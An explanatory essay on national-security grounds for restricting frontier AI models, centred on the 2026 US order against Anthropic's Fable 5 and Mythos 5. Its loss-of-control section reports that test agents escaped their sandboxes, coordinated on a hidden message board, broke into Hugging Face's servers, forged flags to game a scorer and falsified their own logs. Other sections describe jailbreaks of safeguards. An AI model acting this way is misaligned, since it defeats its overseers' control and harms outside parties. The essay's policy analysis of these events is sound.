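# National security as a reason to keep AI systems from gaining influence

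## What does it mean to keep an AI system from gaining influence?

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access did not return until 1 July.

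Governments, and sometimes companies, try to stop an advanced AI system from gaining influence before it has much. They prevent its creation, keep it from the public, exclude it from armed forces and public offices, or deny it legal standing. They usually cite national security as the reason.

An AI system has influence if it can affect decisions, resources or people, whether it acts for its users or on aims of its own. This definition is broad enough to include a program that ranks job applicants and a chatbot that a minister's staff use to draft briefings. A restriction is any measure that stops people from building an AI system, releasing it, giving it a role or granting it legal standing. Examples include an export licence requirement and a company's decision to withhold its own model. A rule that only requires the operator to keep records is not a restriction, because the system stays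 in use.

A model like Fable 5 is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful answers, and anyone with the file and the right hardware can run it. Anthropic does not publish the file but sells access over the internet, which is why it could suspend two models on the day the order arrived. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, and no order can recover the copies people have already downloaded.

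A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change over time. OpenAI's GPT-2 was a frontier model in 2019, but a hobbyist can now train its equal on rented machines. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like this measure because they can set a limit before anyone knows what a model can do. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, since two models trained with the same amount can differ a good deal in what they can do.

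A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones, which work only in specific circumstances. The company says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones too. If that is right, every model on the market can be jailbroken, so the existence of a jailbreak is not by itself a reason to restrict one model rather than another.

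### Whose influence?

People who worry about "AI influence" can mean two different things. One is influence that people exercise through an AI system, as when a criminal has a model write an intrusion tool. The other is influence that a system would use to pursue its own aims, against the wishes of the people running it.

Anthropic had both concerns about Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line. In February 2026, before letting staff use an early version widely, the company held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, or whether it behaves as its makers intend. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the review was meant to ensure that the model itself would not damage the company's internal infrastructure. In April the company decided not to offer the model to the public, largely because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws and other people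 might misuse that skill. Anthropic rated the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as very low, though higher than for its predecessors.

Whether a restriction can work depends on the threat it is meant to address. Vetting customers helps against those who mean harm, but it does little about a system that misbehaves unprompted, because the person exposed to the harm is then the vetted customer or the developer's own engineer. The June order sorted people by nationality, so it could only address the first problem.

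By November 2026 the second problem was alarming people inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between AI power and human control. Outsiders cannot check such testimony, and the employees disagree with each other. According to *'Stop training new models'*, Business Today's account of the same reporting, some think the problems can be fixed and others want training of new models to stop.

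AI systems can also gain influence in a way that fits neither description well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's labour. If AI replaces that labour, the need disappears. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has little reason to keep its citizens represented. This can happen without any system seeking power or any user meaning harm, because firms that hand over functions to AI pull ahead and their competitors follow. People end up "disempowered", which the paper defines as unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

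The argument is conceptual, and it has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this type assume uninterrupted technical progress. But if Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, security restrictions would miss the process they describe, since each step is an ordinary purchase that no security official would think to stop.

### Four places to block it

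Whoever wants to keep a system from gaining influence can act at four points:

- Creation, by stopping or delaying training. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to a passage by its chief executive Dario Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes.
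- Release, by withholding a finished model from the public, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
- Institutional role, by keeping a system out of an army or a public office. In March 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", as Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) recalls; such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it allows officials to exclude the supplier from contracts.
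- Legal standing, by denying a system the capacity to hold rights. A Utah law of 2024 forbids the state's government bodies to recognise an AI system as a legal person.

Blocking a model's creation makes the other three blocks unnecessary. Blocking its release leaves it a good deal of influence, because its developer can still use it. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Unreleased models can also do harm outside the company that built them. Business Today relays a claim linking such models to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

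Legal standing is the most speculative of the four, since today's systems act through accounts and contracts that belong to people or firms. Kulveit and colleagues mention the possibility that some AI systems may come to "effectively own themselves". Such a system could hold resources with no human owner for a government to sanction, and a legislature that denies AI systems legal standing is trying to prevent this before it arises.

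Blocking a system in advance differs from removing one that people already use, and the June order doesn't fit neatly into either category. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, while Mythos was more entrenched. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems. Removal takes a system away from identifiable people, who complain and who may have stopped maintaining the alternative. Blocking in advance is politically easier because the people who lose out never had the system and may not know what they missed.

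An official can in principle justify removing a system by pointing to something it did, but has to rely on tests and forecasts to justify blocking one beforehand. Removal is possible only while someone holds the weights and can switch the model off.

### Who restricts, and to protect what

Governments want to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries and to see those capabilities first. Both motives were visible in June 2026. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, reports that the White House was concerned about China's access to Mythos 5. Ten days before the order, the President had signed a separate executive order on a "voluntary" scheme under which developers show certain models to the government before any other partner. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence think tank RUSI objects that the threshold for including models in the scheme is classified, so outsiders cannot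 see the criteria.

Armed forces have a narrower interest, which is to have AI that nobody else can turn off. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, directs the US security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify a system on which soldiers depend. The Pentagon's related dispute with Anthropic was over the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security notes the irony that, a week after the memorandum, the US government made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum is meant to stop any vendor from doing to the United States.

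Rival states want the capability themselves, or at least don't want to depend on an opponent for it. Anthropic reported, in an account cited by RUSI, that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. US allies also fear dependence. After the June order, Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on others for its technology can be cut off overnight.

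Established companies want to protect both their systems and their markets, and outsiders can rarely tell which motive is behind a company's actions. The June order followed a jailbreak report that, according to RANE, Amazon shared with the administration. Amazon's cloud division was one of the first partners to receive Mythos Preview, so it had reason to care about the model's security, but it also sells its own AI services. No public evidence establishes Amazon's motive. RUSI observes that "trusted partner" status gives a company an advantage in procurement, which gives incumbents some reason to favor tiered access whatever they think of the risk.

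Finally, AI developers restrict their own models. They have reputations and customers to protect, and many of their staff sincerely fear misuse. They also profit when people believe they have a model too powerful to sell.

### Staged release, from GPT-2 to Mythos

Companies restricted AI systems before governments did. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version and withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the feared uses: misleading news, impersonation, abusive content, spam and phishing. The company conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it wanted to limit how many would do so at first and allow time for discussion.

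In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach to publishing GPT-2 "staged release", which means publishing a family of models gradually, smallest first, with time between the stages to study the effects. It published a 345-million-parameter version that month, shared the larger ones with selected partners, and published the full model in November. By then, people in a Cornell University survey had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, a difference OpenAI thought small enough to favour release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company judged too low for use on its own. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

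Critics doubted OpenAI's staged release from the start. EFF, the American digital-rights group, warned in February 2019 that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried risks. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI and had adopted staged release for a model of his own, applauded the intent but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The absence of misuse could mean that the danger was never there or that the nine-month delay helped, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats.

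Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, differed from GPT-2 in two ways. The dispute was over who could use the model rather than whether to release its weights, and the danger was far better documented. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in every major operating system and web browser, including a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The totals are Anthropic's own count, but the software's maintainers have patched the flaws it describes in detail, whereas the propaganda feared from GPT-2 was hypothetical.

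Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners and over forty other organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, and had no plan to make it generally available. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must hold back, did not require these restrictions. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, became available to the general public, and in October the company set up three tiers of access for security professionals. Within six months, Anthropic had moved from withholding the model to sorting users by access. RUSI sees reasonable arguments for tiers but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

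It has also become hard to tell private restrictions from public ones. In late June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, on the administration's recommendation. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Formally, OpenAI chose to limit the release, but it did so two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline.

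Self-restriction can set a developer back, which is some evidence that it is more than marketing. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, newly listed on the stock market, said it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He called the six-week training delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer can bear such delays for a while, but it may not be able to do so for long if its competitors don't also hold back.

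### What "national security" covers

American law has no single definition of national security. The executive order that governs classified documents defines it broadly, as the national defence or foreign relations of the United States. The export-control statute of 2018 has officials identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and largely lets them decide what is essential. RUSI quotes that same wording as the justification for the June order. Invoking national security can therefore give American officials power over a model. In the EU it can instead exempt a model from regulation, because the treaties leave national security to each member state and the AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes.

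In ordinary use, the term "national security" is even looser. Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing applies it to flawed software in hospitals, banks and power grids, and a few paragraphs later gives it as the reason the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Fixing a bug in a web browser and staying ahead of China are both defensible goals, but they call for different restrictions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Such a broad term makes it easy to present an issue as a threat to survival and so take it out of ordinary politics, a move that security scholars call securitisation.

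National security is a broad enough reason that the US government invoked it against Anthropic twice within about three months, for nearly opposite reasons. The supply-chain designation in March came out of a dispute over limits on what the military could do with the company's models, and the order in June came from a fear that the limits on other users were too weak. Judging either claim requires knowing what harm the officials had in mind, who would cause it, and what the model would add to the means they already have. Anthropic says the June letter gave no specific details of the concern.

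## What are the national-security arguments for restriction?

Officials who restrict an AI system on security grounds may fear any of four things. Hostile states or criminals might use it to attack the country. The system itself might act as an adversary. It might fail or refuse when people depend on it. Or it might be persuasive enough to sway elections and officials. Each fear calls for a different restriction, and the evidence is much better for some fears than for others.

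### Misuse by hostile states and criminals

The misuse argument has three premises: that a model gives attackers an ability they would otherwise lack, that some attackers will obtain the model and defeat its safeguards if it is sold to the public, and that the damage they do will outweigh what defenders gain from the same model. If all three are true, the government should limit who has access to the model.

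The evidence that models add to attackers' abilities is strongest for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

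By May the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 3. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and estimates how quickly such skills are growing. The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of narrower hacking tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend, but it is hard to say by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

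A real attack is harder than these simulations. In The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is some evidence on that question, since OpenAI's models got into a real company's servers. But it took hundreds of copies working together with reduced safeguards and a lot of computing power, which is probably more than most criminals could assemble.

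In December 2026 the US government extended the warning to encryption. The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, said jointly with two other government bodies that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that an NSA advisory on the same day called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". Both can be true because adversaries can store encrypted data now and decrypt it years later. The agencies asked for faster upgrades to encryption. They also described widespread use of such AI capabilities, including by criminals and adversaries, as "inevitable". If they are right, limiting access can allow more time for the upgrades, but the upgrades will still be necessary.

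Some attackers do get access, as the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 did. Safeguards slow such people down, though perhaps not by much. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* describes covert tests by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In spring 2026 its investigators tried to get help with planning attacks from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Safeguards on all four platforms, such as refusals and account suspensions, interrupted them, but they obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. The office judged the resulting plans largely viable, but its investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience, and they ran too few trials for statistical significance. So although the tests are good evidence that safeguards fail, they are weak evidence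 of how much a chatbot helps an attacker who already has a search engine.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, recruited in the summer of 2025. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction. The core sequence of three tasks was completed by 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference in this main outcome was not statistically significant.

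The AI group did somewhat better in other respects, with higher success rates on four of the five tasks and members who tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

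Sceptics can fairly cite this trial against claims that a chatbot turns a novice into a bioweapons maker, but it doesn't settle the matter. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested are now more than a year old. The participants were novices, whereas a hostile state would employ trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes.

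According to Just Security, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blames the June order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". That may be a fair complaint about Anthropic's publicity, but it doesn't refute the cyber results, which come from a government institute that doesn't sell the model. A better argument against restriction is that it could cut off defenders along with attackers and leave everyone less safe. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models.

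The misuse argument therefore supports limiting access while still letting defenders use the models. The US administration did roughly this on 26 June 2026, when it approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Such limits have to come early because nobody can recall a model once it has been copied. A government that also fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else, and to keep doing so) will also want to restrict the rival's access to chips and stolen weights. Neither argument justifies keeping a model from the government's own vetted staff.

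### The system as an adversary

The argument from loss of control is a reason to restrict everyone, including the government that wants the restriction. If a model can get around its operators' controls, sometimes does so without being asked, and may do serious harm before the operators notice, it endangers whoever runs it, however trustworthy they are. Nobody should therefore build or run such a model until the controls are better.

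The main evidence is the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. The models ran as agents, with many copies each working through a long task without supervision. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no general internet access and no way to communicate with the other agents. But all the agents could install software from a shared internal service.

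According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this service was the weak point. Agents in earlier training runs had been leaving each other notes there since May, and had found a way to make the service send internet requests for them. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the service out, OpenAI's security team closed one route the agents had used. The team then rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the notes. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

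Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened on the board. The three investigators, from the AI-testing non-profit METR and the research group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet. Over the next two days, about 700 agents joined an attack that used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. By then agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

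The agents had a very small goal. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and at least some of these were impossible. Nearly all the exercises the agents discussed on the board came from this group. Within hours they had worked out how to forge the flags. In their recorded reasoning, however, they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in. Many agents had joined the attack after reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

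The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact their report. OpenAI's account agrees with theirs on the main events, but the company drew partly on their work, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report on the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". He is probably right, but this makes little difference to the security argument, because Hugging Face still lost control of its servers. A more serious objection is that people were careless, so the remedy is competent security rather than a ban. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking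 out of their test environments. One internal team had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't grasp its significance.

Better security would surely have helped, but the agents were back online within three days of the security team's intervention, which suggests that closing known holes isn't enough. The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, which monitoring depends on. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

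The incident is therefore strong evidence that current systems can evade controls and attack outsiders without being told to, but it is no evidence that a system wants power for its own sake. It was also not a full loss of control, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down. The company and one of the investigators both call it a "warning shot". The investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, said it might be the last one.

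The model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, so a ban on public release would not have prevented it. Only earlier restrictions, on training and in-house use, could have helped. OpenAI's review found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had then reinforced it. After the incident, the company quarantined the model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. A government that took such a model for its own exclusive use would take on the same danger. Even testing is risky, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to find out what its models could do, and a government laboratory would have the same reason to reduce them.

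### Failure in a vital function

An army or a hospital may come to rely on an AI system until nobody there can do the job without it. If the system stops working, people may die before anyone finds a substitute. Those who make this argument conclude that AI should stay out of vital functions, or at least that no institution should let a single system become irreplaceable.

One argument for restriction is that AI systems can make mistakes, but the evidence for it comes from tests designed for other purposes. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's simulated attack in seven of ten attempts, though it was the best model the institute had tested. Such failures matter more to an air-defence crew, which may get only one chance, than to an attacker, who can try again. In the laboratory trial, novices received wrong answers that many of them lacked the knowledge to recognise. But neither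 result shows how often a model would fail at a particular job in a hospital, or whether it would fail more often than the staff do. A sceptic can reasonably ask for both figures before agreeing to keep a system out.

A system may also refuse tasks, which is the Pentagon's complaint about Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A refusal written into a supplier's terms is at least predictable, so a buyer can plan around it or buy elsewhere, and it may also be a safeguard working as intended.

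Someone may also disconnect the system, as happened to allied governments in June 2026. An American memorandum forbids suppliers to do this to US forces, but the administration that issued it also wants as much commercial AI as it can get. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal-policy institute in New York, told Just Security that this made the memorandum a "study in conflicting impulses".

The argument from unreliability supports restricting the roles AI systems fill, and sometimes particular suppliers, but it has little bearing on what the public may use. A buyer can often reduce the risk without excluding a system or supplier, for instance by contracting with two suppliers or having staff keep practising the work themselves. The surest protection against disconnection is to hold a copy of the model's weights, but the misuse argument supports leaving them with the developer.

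### Persuading voters and officials

To threaten an election, an AI system would have to persuade voters better than existing campaigners do, reach enough of them, and have an effect that lasted until they voted. Whoever controlled such a system would gain political power that no voter had granted, and the state would have grounds to keep the system out of campaigns and away from officials.

The evidence on AI's persuasive skill is now strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with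 an AI about a non-political topic. To strengthen the human side, the researchers used 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

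AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from the volume of text it produces. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed a model to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

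When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, no effect on a new donation decision remained after about four and a half months. Two points could still matter in a close race if they carried over into votes, but the study measured attitudes. Its participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, and few voters will give a campaign's chatbot 14 minutes. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. A company whose chatbot millions of people already consult can reach people much more easily than a foreign agent can.

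The study is weaker evidence about officials, because none of the participants was making a real government decision. Officials have advisers and a professional interest in not being fooled, but those who use the same model every day give it far more than one conversation in which to persuade them. The researchers also raise the possibility that a system with aims of its own might persuade the people who audit it, which would make persuasion part of the loss-of-control problem.

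These findings give some support to rules limiting the roles AI systems may fill, such as barring them from canvassing voters or from advising officials without a second source. They also suggest a milder rule, a speed limit on political chatbots, because slowing the model down removed its advantage over the coached debaters. A legislature could impose that limit without withholding any model. Limiting access to approved customers could make matters worse, because the government would then choose which campaigns got the most persuasive model. A ruling party with privileged access to a model would be as worrying as a foreign government with the same access. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers may gain power too, since they decide which positions their models will argue for.

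### Is security the real reason?

A government can have a sound security argument and still restrict a model for another reason. It may want to punish a company that defied it, or to keep a persuasive tool out of its opponents' hands.

In August 2026 a US federal judge, Rita Lin, found that one of the Pentagon's two supply-chain designations of Anthropic violated the First Amendment and was "based on a desire to make a public example" of the company. In September an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that the restrictions built into Claude posed a national-security risk. Freedom Bunker reports both rulings. They don't strictly contradict each other because they concern separate designations, and the department may have acted out of both a real security concern and a grudge.

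The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the executive can pull a model from the market without publishing its reasons, meeting a set threshold or offering an appeal. According to the institute, Michael has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". This does not ease suspicion of these controls, since a company can fail to cooperate without endangering anyone.

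Some kinds of evidence would help to tell the two motives apart:

- Whether the restriction covers every model with the dangerous ability, or only the one whose maker has annoyed the government.
- Whether officials had test results or intelligence before they acted, and whether the decision came soon after an unrelated quarrel.
- What the company must do to get the restriction lifted. Fixing a flaw points to security, while dropping a lawsuit or changing a model's politics does not.
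- Whether the government limits its own use. This is a fair test only if the stated fear is loss of control or political influence, because a government worried about misuse has good reason to exempt itself.

The events of June 2026 are mixed evidence on whether the order was motivated by security. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "baffling", and Just Security explains why. The administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China, yet it cut close allies off from Anthropic's models, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent security policy. But two weeks later the administration also got OpenAI to limit a new model, which would be surprising if it had simply wanted to hurt Anthropic.

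The other tests depend on documents that outsiders can't see. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that in October 2026 the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Secrecy alone proves little, because publishing a jailbreak would help attackers use it. But officials could still show the evidence to a judge or to outside experts with security clearance, and refusing would count against them.

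## Can a government withhold a finished model from the public?

A government can withhold a finished model if the developer runs it on servers the developer controls and obeys the order. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market with one letter, and Fable stayed off for nearly three weeks. It is much less clear whether the letter was legal or made anyone safer.

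### A voluntary review

President Trump had ordered a gentler arrangement ten days earlier. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counts, let the government examine the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get early access.

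The order's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Summaries often say they come before public release, but that is usually a later step, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware, but Trump abandoned it in May.

The executive order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. But a closing section preserves every department's existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports. The June letter therefore went against the spirit of the order without violating its terms.

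The framework was not due until 1 August, so Anthropic had none to follow when it released the two models on 9 June. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that the US and UK governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. If so, their reviews did not prevent a dispute over the model's safeguards three days later. A government that relies on such reviews will still want some way to act afterwards.

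### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of vetted partners for defensive security work. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found prompts that got around the safeguards. Fable then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

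Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Just Security cites. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose money if Fable became unavailable. This makes it less likely that Amazon acted only to hurt a competitor.

The two sides disagree about what happened next, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic says a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

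The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. An export rule that did not cover Americans therefore stopped them from using an American product at home.

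HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply. A provider with that information could respond to a future order of this kind by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would then have much less reason to object, and a government might find it easier to keep the order in place.

### Is access to a model an export?

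The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules on what American companies may send abroad. To change those rules, it usually publishes a proposal and waits for comments. It can avoid that wait by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once.

The bureau has often sent such letters to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually about particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented, though not the use of a letter itself. The letter covered every foreign national and a product that had needed no licence the day before.

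Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, examines the letter's two legal bases. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is hard to see how that covers a Canadian paralegal, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The other is a provision of the 2018 export-control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits a new AI model better, but it doesn't establish that using the model is an export.

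If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, American law "deems" this an export to that person's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States. For example, an engineer in California who gives controlled chip designs to a French colleague has legally exported them to France. It is difficult to apply this rule to a hosted model because it is unclear what the company has released.

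The weights would be the easiest thing to control, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the company's servers and never reach customers. As Rozenshtein points out, a control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who may include some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

Commerce could argue instead that the model's answers are exports. Its rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some answers about hacking might qualify. But the licence requirement in the letter named the two models and did not mention any category of answer. Most questions people ask a general-purpose model are also unrelated to controlled items.

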